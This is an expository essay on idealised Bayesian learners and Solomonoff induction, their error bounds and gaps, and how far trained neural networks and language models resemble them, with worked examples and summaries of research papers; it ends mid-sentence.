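# Idealised models of learning and the failures of trained neural networks

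## What an idealised learner is and what it guarantees

An idealised learner is a mathematical model of a learner that has unlimited computation, considers every hypothesis in a stated set, and revises its probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. Researchers who study the foundations of agency often reason about such learners and hope that their conclusions carry over to real AI systems. Most of those systems are neural networks, which make mistakes that seem foreign to an ideal reasoner. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then confidently mislabel a copy with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Whether an idealised learner would avoid such mistakes depends on what the mathematics guarantees, which is less than the phrase "ideal reasoner" suggests.

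### The Bayesian mixture

The standard setting is sequence prediction. Symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the learner assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. This setting also covers tasks such as image classification, because if a sequence alternates between images and their labels, classifying an image means predicting the next symbol.

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a complete rule that assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols. Before seeing any data the learner gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$, a positive number, and the weights add up to one. It then averages. The result is the Bayesian mixture, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define as

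$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the string $x$. To predict the next symbol $a$ after a history $x$, the learner computes $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$. That amounts to averaging the hypotheses' predictions with weights that change as data come in:

$$\xi(a\mid x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(x)\,\nu(a\mid x),\qquad w_\nu(x)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

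The expression for $w_\nu(x)$ is Bayes' rule. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the observed data more probability than the hypotheses did on average, and loses weight when it gave less.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it always lands heads, and each has weight 1/2. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. After seeing them, the weight on "always heads" rises to 8/9, and the mixture predicts a fourth head with probability 17/18. A single tail would permanently reduce the weight on "always heads" to zero.

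### Solomonoff induction

The mixture needs a set of hypotheses and a set of weights, and both choices affect its predictions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to some number in the same range. A learner sees that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers. A learner that starts with equal weight on every function therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it would with no observations. To guess 0, it must start with more weight on the function $x$ than on, say, $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ taken modulo 19, which fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. A preference for one explanation over others that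 fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias, and a learner needs one however much data it has.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias towards short programs. His hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program can generate, including random ones, since a program may use random bits. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object or process is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two strings of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints a thousand 9s, so that string has low complexity, whereas a program for a typical random string has to contain the string itself. Solomonoff induction is the Bayesian mixture over all these hypotheses, each with a prior weight of about $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

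Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the standard version of the theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, includes programs that may at some point stop producing output. The simpler version, a mixture over ordinary computable probability distributions, leaves them out. This difference matters for one result below.

### The error bound

To say how well the mixture predicts, one needs a measure of error. At each step, take the gap between the true probability and the predicted probability of each possible symbol, square the gaps and add them up. Average this over the histories that the true process $\mu$ generates, then sum over all steps, without end:

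$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\mu}\sum_{a}\bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 .$$

This is the total expected squared prediction error. If the true process is among the hypotheses and has prior weight $w$, then

$$S\;\le\;\ln 2\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w\,\mu(x)$. The mixture therefore gives every string at least $w$ times the probability that the truth gives it, so the ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $1/w$ and its logarithm is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. The average of that logarithm under the true process is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much worse one predicts by using $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. This divergence is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual steps. At each step, the squared error is at most $\ln 2$ times the divergence,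 an inequality that Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take from the textbook literature. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

For the coin that always lands heads, $w$ is 1/2 and the bound is 0.69. The actual total over infinitely many tosses is about 0.21.

With Solomonoff's weights, $\log_2(1/w)$ is at most $K$. If a process's shortest program is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen characters of text, the learner's total error is at most $100\times\ln 2$, or about 69. A fifty-fifty prediction of a bit that the true process had already fixed adds 1/2 to this total, so the learner can make at most 138 such predictions. For a process that needs a million bits, the bound is about 693,000, which is still finite, so the error per step must tend towards zero over an endless sequence. Some texts, including *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and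 Kolmogorov Complexity*, give bounds half as large because they count the gap for only one of the two binary symbols.

The bound limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Suppose the data come from a short program that prints a billion zeros and then switches to ones. After the billionth zero, the mixture predicts another zero with near certainty, because a program that prints only zeros is even shorter and has fitted every observation. The next symbol is a one, so the ideal learner is confidently wrong. It recovers quickly and the total error stays within the bound, but that doesn't help anyone who needed that particular prediction.

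### What the bound assumes

The derivation used the weight of the true process, so it assumed that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption is called realisability. When it fails, statisticians call the model misspecified, and more data may not correct the learner's predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the learner considers only "fair" and "always heads". The first tail eliminates "always heads". From then on, the mixture predicts heads with probability 1/2, at a squared error of 0.32 per toss, and the total error grows without limit.

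Solomonoff induction addresses this by using a set of hypotheses so large that it excludes only uncomputable processes. Sterkenburg objects that this is still a restriction, and that it commits defenders of the method to a claim about nature that is hard to evaluate. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it matters less for the comparison with neural networks, since nobody blames their failures on uncomputable physics. A weaker guarantee holds even when the true process is outside the set. It concerns log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what actually happened. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the set by at most $\log_2$ of one over that hypothesis's weight. For the misspecified coin, this guarantees only that the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the fair-coin hypothesis,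 which is not very useful.

Unlimited computation is a strong assumption, because it requires the learner to know what every program in its set outputs, however long the program takes to run. Such a learner is logically omniscient, meaning that it has no uncertainty about mathematics, while every actual reasoner has a lot. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of aligned AI, illustrates the problem with a box that contains an elaborate mechanism. A ball goes in through one chute and might come out of either of two others. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which mechanism is in the box, but it cannot represent a reasoner who knows the mechanism fully and still cannot work out where the ball will come out.

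No computer can run such a learner, even with unlimited memory and time. Sterkenburg presents the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some computable predictor did converge to the right predictions on every computable sequence. We can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far, starting with none, and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. This procedure makes the sequence computable, but the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor is universal. Every predictor people can build, including a neural network, therefore has some computable sequence on which it never learns. The theorem alone gives no reason to expect that anyone will encounter that sequence.

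Finally, the data must keep coming from the same process, though that process can change its behaviour over time. A source that behaves one way for a year and another way afterwards is still a single process, but it has a longer program and therefore a larger bound. The mathematics does not guarantee that a learner whose error has become tiny on one source will have tiny error after a switch to another, though people often assume this informally. The bound for the combined process may allow many new mistakes after the switch.

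### What the bound leaves open

Program length depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the universal reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, one can design a machine on which its complexity is 1. They reply that such a machine would be absurdly contrived, and that a short program can translate between any two natural machines, so complexities on the two differ by no more than that program's length. They also concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". The difference can be large. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, a process with a complexity of 100 on one machine may have a complexity of 1,100 on another, which raises its error bound from 69 to about 762. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. According to Sterkenburg,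 any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of machine and computing limits. Calling a real system an approximation of the ideal therefore means very little unless the machine is specified.

The bound is an average. It implies that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, which still allows them to fail on individual sequences whose total probability is zero. Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, showed that these exceptions can include random sequences as well as freakish ones, such as a fair coin that lands heads for ever. For some universal predictors of Levin's type, the predictions fail to converge on certain sequences that are random in the sense of Per Martin-Löf, which means that they pass every effective statistical test for being a typical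 product of the true process. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports a later theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that such a sequence exists for every universal mixture of this type, and extends both results from the fair coin to a wider family of processes. He builds the sequence bit by bit, appending a 0 whenever the universal predictor gives the lengthened string no more probability than the true process does, and a 1 otherwise. The predictor's probability for the growing string then never exceeds the true one, which is enough to make the sequence random.

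As Saarinen argues, these results count against calling Solomonoff induction a gold standard. But they do little to explain why a network mislabels a photograph. The exceptional sequences together have probability zero, so a learner whose data come from the true process will almost surely never see one. Hutter and Muchnik also proved that the mixture over ordinary computable distributions does converge on every random sequence.

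The gap that matters most for neural networks follows from how error is measured. The measure averages over the histories that the true process generates, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often the occasion for it arises. In the 100-bit process, suppose that a certain kind of input appears once in a hundred steps. A learner that made an error of 1/2 on it every time would reach the bound of 69 after about 14,000 steps, so it must eventually improve. If the input appears only once in a trillion steps, the learner could keep making the same error for well over a hundred trillion steps without exceeding the bound, which is longer than any learner will run. If the process never produces the input, the bound does not restrict the learner's answer to it.

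The mixture may still have an answer for such an input, but that answer can depend on the prior. Suppose two programs agree on everything the process produces and disagree only about images it never produces. Both predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes from its value in the prior, and the shorter program dominates. Its answer might be the one a person would give, but no theorem guarantees this, and which program is shorter can depend on the reference machine.

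### Trained networks

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each label. Engineers start with more or less random parameters and choose a loss, which is a score for how badly the outputs fit the right answers. For language models, this is the log loss on the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training by gradient descent, the computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on a batch of training examples, makes all those changes at once, and repeats with another batch. The examples come from some process, the training distribution, and inputs from any other process are out of distribution. Training produces one setting of the parameters. Nobody has written down a prior, and the procedure doesn't explicitly keep a weighted list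 of rival hypotheses. The network's inductive bias comes from its form and the details of its training, and researchers have to discover it by experiment. The error bound above applies to the exact mixture, and Li and Teng prove that even a close approximation can do far worse than the mixture in processes of low prior weight.

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain why one might start with the ideal despite these differences. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess because a chess position, unlike a step in arithmetic, does not determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search that tree, but programmers used the concepts of trees and backtracking to design chess programs and judge whether a shortcut was sound.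 Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similarly precise account of the problem for intelligence in general before asking whether a practical system solves it. On this view, the ideal is more a statement of the problem than a prediction of how real systems behave.

They considered Solomonoff induction incomplete too. It treats the learner as outside the world, receiving a stream of observations from it, whereas a real system is a physical part of the world it is learning about. It also assumes that the learner has no uncertainty about mathematics. Their agenda lists both as open problems.

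### Comparing a failure with the ideal

The bound and its gaps suggest that we can examine any particular failure of a trained network by asking what the ideal learner would do with the same data.

An ideal learner avoids the failure when the true process is among its hypotheses and the relevant inputs come up often enough that persistent errors on them would exceed the bound. The network's mistake then comes from a limitation the ideal learner does not have, such as too few parameters, a poor search through parameter settings, or a bias that excludes the right answer.

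In other cases the ideal learner fails too, because the data support the wrong answer. In the example of the billion zeros, better reasoning would not have improved the prediction, and only different data or a different prior would have.

The remaining possibility is that the theory doesn't determine whether the ideal learner would fail too. The failure occurs on inputs that the process rarely or never generates, and the ideal learner's answer depends on prior weights that no theorem fixes. People can easily mistake this for a case where the ideal learner avoids the failure, because they tend to assume it would answer as a sensible person would, and then treat that assumption as a mathematical result.

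The condition about equal data matters in all three cases. A person who finds a network's error absurd has usually seen much that the network has not, including years of objects that keep their identity while the light changes. An ideal learner with that experience might well avoid the error, but the theorems may guarantee much less about one that has seen only the network's labelled photographs.

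## How far trained networks resemble the ideal

Comparing a network's mistakes with an ideal learner's behaviour is informative only if the two learners resemble each other. Some researchers think they do, and describe deep learning as a crude form of Solomonoff induction. A language model learns at two stages, and could resemble the ideal at either. During training, gradient descent adjusts its parameters. During use, examples in the prompt change its predictions while the parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

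*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that the usual form of Solomonoff induction has no training stage and only predicts the continuation of one sequence. A dataset could be joined into a single string, but then the order of the items would count as evidence, and a sorted dataset would suggest a different process from a shuffled one. The paper therefore describes a learner that spreads prior weight over many reference machines and updates those weights on each training sequence. Its average excess error per sequence falls to zero as the dataset grows, and it is itself a form of Solomonoff induction. The ideal can therefore cover both training and prediction, and real networks can be compared with it at each stage.

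### Why training on many sources produces a mixture

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, start from a mathematical reason to expect some resemblance. Suppose the training sequences come from many sources, and a share $w_\nu$ of them comes from source $\nu$. The probability that a randomly chosen training sequence is $x$ is then $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, which is the Bayesian mixture again, with each source's share of the data as its prior weight. A predictor $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to sequences has an expected log loss of

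$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\pi(x)\bigr]=H(\xi)+\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the mixture's own loss, and no predictor can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\xi$ are identical. Training that minimises the log loss therefore moves the predictor towards the Bayesian mixture, although nobody gave it a list of hypotheses or programmed Bayes' rule into it.

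The two coins from the previous section show how this happens. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. One in eight of the fair coin's sequences begins with three heads, as does every sequence from the other coin. Of all the training sequences that begin this way, 17 in 18 continue with a fourth head, which is the figure Bayes' rule gave. A predictor that has learned the frequencies in its training data therefore updates like a Bayesian on these two hypotheses.

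The result holds only if the network can represent the mixture, gradient descent finds the parameters that do so, and the data is effectively unlimited. On a fixed training set, a predictor that has memorised the set achieves the lowest possible loss. If only one training sequence begins with a particular fifty symbols, that predictor assigns probability 1 to the fifty-first symbol of that sequence. Only the network's inductive bias, or limits on how long and how well it trains, can keep it from memorising the set.

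Even when all the conditions hold, each source's prior weight is its share of the training data, so a common source outweighs a rare one regardless of complexity. Like the error bound, the loss doesn't restrict predictions after histories that never occur.

### Networks trained on random programs

If the mixture reflects the training data, then training on the output of random programs should push a network towards Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with random programs in a language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network, in three sizes, to predict the next symbol, using 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences per step. The two most relevant kinds here are the transformer and the LSTM. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, has direct access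 to all the earlier symbols when it makes a prediction. An LSTM is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, so the experiment used a simpler problem with a known right answer. The networks predicted bits from random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. An existing algorithm, Context Tree Weighting, computes the exact Bayesian mixture over such sources. The experiment measured regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source. On 6,000 test sequences of the training length, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the exact algorithm. In one plotted example, the transformer's predictions almost match the exact ones at every step. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that behaves as a Bayesian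 mixture, at least over a family of sources that a short algorithm can handle.

The evidence from random programs is weaker. The researchers compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which they calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. Every network beat this bound, even though the bound uses knowledge of the program and the networks had only its output. But a network can beat the bound and still be far from the ideal. If the bound is 50 bits and a network's loss is 45, the ideal predictor's loss might still be 20. The regret also rose with the length of the underlying program, and networks trained on random programs improved only slightly on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

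The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while the LSTMs did best. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the transformers' poor results mainly to positional encodings, numbers that indicate each symbol's position in the sequence. Training covered only the encodings for positions 1 to 256, and LSTMs don't use positional encodings at all.

The exact algorithm carries on past symbol 256 without trouble because it assumes from the start that one source governs the whole sequence. The transformer's training data were equally consistent with a rule that continues past that point and one that changes at symbol 257. A Solomonoff learner trained on the same data would probably continue the old rule, but only because of its prior.

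Some transformers can handle long sequences. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports a transformer of 59.5 million parameters, trained on step-by-step records of random programs of at most 128 lines each. It then executed programs written by people, with records up to 60 times longer, and got every token right. The model used a scaffolding procedure called PENCIL. Its task was easier than Solomonoff induction in one important way, because it was given the program to run and did not have to infer it from the output.

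### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

Networks also generalise from limited data. The argument about minimising loss can't explain this, because a great many functions fit the data equally well. One explanation is that a network's parameters are biased towards simple functions before training starts.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a small network that took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and produced a single 0 or 1. There are $2^{128}$ functions of this kind, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers set the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function each setting produced. Some functions came up repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$,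 and ten billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. The curve the researchers fitted to the frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and spans about 39 orders of magnitude from the most to the least likely. All the high-probability functions were simple by a standard measure of how far the string of a function's outputs can be compressed.

Simple functions have an advantage because many different parameter settings produce them. For example, if the last parameter added to the output is a large negative number, the network returns 0 whatever its earlier layers compute, so a huge range of settings for those layers give the same constant function. A complicated function requires many parameters to have particular values at once.

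The general form of the result is a bound on the probability that random parameters produce a function $f$,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. This looks very like Solomonoff's prior weight of $2^{-K}$. The bound has limits, though. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) acknowledges, the theory doesn't explain why networks are biased at all, only that any strong bias they have should favour simplicity.

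The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability. It makes complicated functions unlikely, but a simple function may still be extremely unlikely, whereas Solomonoff induction gives every short program substantial weight. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that functions drawn at random tend to have probabilities near the limit. This helps with typical functions but doesn't guarantee that a particular simple function is likely.

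They did obtain a guarantee that resembles the error bound for the Bayesian mixture. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random parameters produce a function that fits all $m$ training examples, and suppose that training picks one of the fitting functions at random, in proportion to its probability under random parameters. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the expected error rate $\epsilon$ on new inputs satisfies

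$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If $P(U)$ is $2^{-1000}$, there are 10,000 examples and $\delta$ is 0.05, the error rate is at most about 7%. The term $\ln(1/P(U))$ has the same role as the prior weight in the earlier bound. Like that bound, this one covers only new inputs drawn from the training distribution. It also depends on an assumption, which the researchers call informal, that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data.

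Together, these ideas give an informal argument that deep learning is a computationally limited version of Solomonoff induction. Among programs of some fixed length, say 1,000 bits, a task that needs only 100 bits leaves the other 900 free, so a fraction $2^{-100}$ of the programs perform it. A uniform prior over programs of fixed length therefore gives exponentially more weight to simpler behaviour. A large network can act as a computer with limited time and memory, whose program is its parameters. Simple functions again leave many parameters free, so they fill more of parameter space. Fitting the data removes the settings that predict badly, and a simple function probably occupies most of the remaining space.

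The argument is a plausible answer to the old question of how a network can search an enormous set of functions without settling on one that fits the data but generalises badly. Its last step is the weakest, because gradient descent doesn't choose from the remaining settings at random.

### Search, computation and the measure of simplicity

Gradient descent moves by small changes, so to reach a solution it needs a path along which the loss mostly keeps falling. A simple solution may have no such path. Suppose an input has 100 switches and the correct label says whether an odd number of switches in some secret subset are on. The rule has a short description, since 100 bits are enough to specify the subset. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so an ideal learner that considers every subset would identify the right one after little more than 100 examples.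 Ordinary linear algebra can do the same. But a guess that includes just one wrong switch matches the correct labels exactly half the time, like any other wrong subset. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal that it is close, and for large subsets it fails in practice.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They designed a training objective that rewards both a good fit and parameters with a short description. They also built a simple solution to one algorithmic task by hand, which showed that the network could represent it. The objective correctly favoured this solution, which generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random parameters failed to find it, so the difficulty in that experiment lay in the search.

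A system built around a network may still be able to find such rules. For example, a language model that can write and run a program could solve the puzzle of the switches with linear algebra. The limitation applies to what gradient descent can put directly into the parameters.

Another difference is the amount of computation available for each prediction. Solomonoff induction includes programs that run for a trillion steps between one symbol and the next, whereas a transformer computes each prediction with a fixed number of layers. Shaw and colleagues show that a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer, but in their construction the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of steps the computer takes. Shortcuts can do some computations in fewer layers. Models that write out intermediate reasoning can also do more computation before they answer, though still a finite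 amount.

Networks and the ideal may also differ in what counts as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that one can read any prior as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest descriptions. Saying that networks are biased towards simple functions therefore means little without specifying what counts as simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of simplicity and found that they broadly agreed but picked up different kinds of regularity. The transformers that failed on long sequences are a good example of a mismatch. "Keep applying the same rule" is a very simple instruction in most programming languages, but it may not be simple for a network that has to handle unfamiliar positional encodings.

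Ebtekar and colleagues respond by dropping the search for an absolute measure of simplicity. They define simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to, and count only the further information that a program needs. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains information about the data. This is a reasonable way to justify a prior, but it doesn't establish whether the prior built into a particular network is close to that one.

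The freedom to choose a reference machine also weakens one formal argument that trained networks resemble the ideal. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) offer a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. They describe a text by a program that contains the model, a version of the text compressed with the model's predictions, and a few extra numbers. A better model compresses the text further, so a lower loss means a shorter program. The difficulty is the length of the model, since seven billion parameters at 16 bits each would add 112 billion bits to every program.

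Wan and Mei build the trained parameters into the reference machine, so that they no longer count towards program length. Sterkenburg's point about reference machines implies that the same can be done for any predictor. Even a badly trained predictor's own probabilities would then be derived as the approximation to Solomonoff induction. The experiments on random programs are much better evidence, because they compare a network with a standard that doesn't depend on the network.

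### Averaging over networks

A Bayesian mixture averages over its hypotheses, whereas ordinary training ends with one setting of the parameters. When many settings fit the training data but give different predictions for a new input, an exact Bayesian mixture would be less confident. A single network gives the prediction of whichever setting training happened to reach.

This is consistent with the finding that one transformer can match a Bayesian mixture. That transformer averages over the possible sources of the sequence it is given, because training rewarded doing so, but not over the different networks that would have fitted its training data equally well. Those networks may make different predictions at symbol 257.

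Bayesian neural networks are an attempt to add the missing average. One starts with a prior $p(\theta)$ over parameter settings $\theta$, usually an independent bell curve for each parameter. After seeing the training data $D$, each setting has a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. To predict the output $y$ for an input $x$, one averages over all the settings:

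$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers estimate it from samples. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method starts from one setting and repeatedly makes a random change, following rules that ensure that, in the long run, it visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers then average the predictions of the visited settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the most accurate methods of this kind, uses gradients to reach distant settings that are still probable. Methods that need less computation fit a simple distribution around one good solution, or train several networks from different starting points and average their answers.

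Each of these is an approximation, and a chain can spend all its time near where it started. Even a perfect sample from the posterior would be far from Solomonoff induction, because the hypotheses are only the functions that one network design can express, and their prior weights come from normal distributions over the parameters. It isn't clear that exact averaging under such a prior would generalise better than gradient descent, since the success of ordinary networks is evidence about a different learning procedure. Still, if a failure comes from committing to one parameter setting, Bayesian neural networks should reduce it. Researchers have tested this on adversarial examples and on inputs from outside the training distribution.

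### Do language models update as Bayesians?

Many researchers have proposed that in-context learning in real language models is approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of the same coin.

A Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, which requires the prediction for the next observation to equal the prediction for any later one, given only what has been seen so far. Suppose a coin has landed heads 15 times in 50 tosses, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or about 0.308. Now suppose the learner samples the next toss from its own prediction and treats the result as real. An invented head raises its estimate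 to 0.321 and an invented tail lowers it to 0.302, but the average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 0.308. Invented tosses contain no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change the prediction on average, and a model whose predictions drift on average when it reads its own output is treating its guesses as evidence.

Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a set of observations, let them generate more, and compared the results with sequences from an exact Bayesian model. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model, though GPT-4 fell outside it for coins with a 30% or 50% chance of heads. With 100 generated tosses, more of the models drifted outside the range.

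Numbers drawn from a bell curve gave worse results. After 100 observations and 50 generated values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models tested on invented patient records, also departed from the Bayesian reference. As the prompt grew, uncertainty shrank at close to the right rate for GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations.

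The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The drift over long sequences is weak support for this, because small errors accumulate. As they recognise, a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Accumulated error is a less plausible explanation for the results of the shorter tests with bell-curve data.

The martingale property in this form follows from treating the data as exchangeable, which a Bayesian mixture over all the sources of human text might not do. People who make up coin tosses avoid long runs, for example, and a column of numbers in a document often follows a trend. An ideal learner trained on such text would give some weight to these possibilities and could therefore fail the test, at least until the prompt had made them implausible. The results are thus strong evidence against the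 claim that language models perform the textbook calculation for independent data, but weaker evidence against the claim that they approximate a mixture over whatever produced their training text. The experiments don't show whether the models fail because they approximate such a mixture or because they simply make errors.

A later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), agrees that these violations refute an exact match with Bayesian prediction, and notes that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answer. But it argues for judging the violations by how much they increase log loss. If a model's predictions stay close to the Bayesian ones at each step, its total loss can stay close too, even when it fails the exact test. The paper also compares the models with simple predictors that estimate a frequency without Bayesian averaging. This is a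 sensible check, because after many coin tosses predictors with and without Bayesian averaging give nearly the same answers.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the drift as something to correct. If a model satisfies the martingale property, one can use its predictions to recover an implied distribution over the unknown quantity, such as the coin's bias, even though nobody built that quantity into the model. The paper reports that a stabilising procedure makes a language model coherent in this sense. Coherence is a weaker property than accuracy, since a Bayesian with a poor prior is also coherent.

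The gap in log loss is useful for judging how well a model predicts overall, but it is less useful for predicting failures because, like the error bound, it gives little weight to rare prompts.

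## Why an almost ideal predictor can still fail badly in rare cases

Training reaches the exact Bayesian mixture only under the ideal conditions that Grau-Moya and colleagues assume, and real training falls at least slightly short of them. Li and Teng worked out how much harm a small shortfall can do in a preprint of October 2026.

A predictor $\rho$ is trained on sequences from many processes, called environments, and is compared with the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over those environments. The gap $\eta$ is the extra log loss of $\rho$ relative to $\xi$, in bits, summed over all the symbols in a sequence and averaged over training sequences. Because $\eta$ is a total, a small value means the predictor is extremely close to the ideal. A network that lost 0.01 bits more per symbol than the mixture would have a gap of 10 bits after a thousand symbols.

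In an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w$, the total expected squared error of $\rho$ satisfies

$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2\tfrac1w}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{w}}\right)^2 .$$

When $\eta$ is zero, this is the error bound for the exact mixture. Otherwise the bound is of order $\log(1/w)+\eta/w$, and in a rare environment the second term can be far larger than the first. The second term is divided by $w$ because an environment that supplies a billionth of the training data adds only a billionth of its loss to the average.

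### Spoiling a million predictions

An upper limit may be too pessimistic, so Li and Teng also constructed predictors that come close to it. For example, an environment might print a fixed string of random-looking bits and then zeros forever. Its prior weight might be $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, and the mixture might give the opening string about the same probability. A predictor could then copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after this opening, where it would make fifty-fifty guesses for the next $N$ bits, stopping early if a one appears.

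Replacing a prediction of a binary symbol with a fifty-fifty guess adds at most one bit of log loss. The predictor guesses only in sequences that begin with the opening, so each guess adds at most $2^{-30}$ bits to the average loss. If $\eta$ is $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth of a bit, the predictor can guess at $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) symbols without adding more than $\eta$ to the average loss.

In the chosen environment the opening always occurs, so the predictor makes all of those bad guesses. Each guess has a squared error of 1/4 for the zero and 1/4 for the one. The total error is 524,288, while the exact mixture's error in the same environment is at most about 21. The theorem limits the total error of a predictor with this gap to about 735,000, so this construction reaches about 71% of the limit.

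The bad predictions could also be confident. Giving the correct symbol a probability of only 1/1,024 adds at most ten bits of loss, so the same $\eta$ allows more than 100,000 such errors.

The construction only works if the opening is about as improbable as the environment itself. If many other environments began the same way, the mixture would assign the opening a higher probability, and spoiling the predictions after it would do more harm on average. Li and Teng prove that Solomonoff induction includes infinitely many suitable environments. Their openings consist of $m$ ones, a zero and then $m$ further bits. For each $m$ there are $2^m$ such openings but fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so at least one opening has no program that short. The initial ones and zero determine the opening's length, so no opening is the beginning of another. Li and Teng can therefore use a standard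 theorem to show that the mixture's probability for the opening is within a constant factor of the environment's weight.

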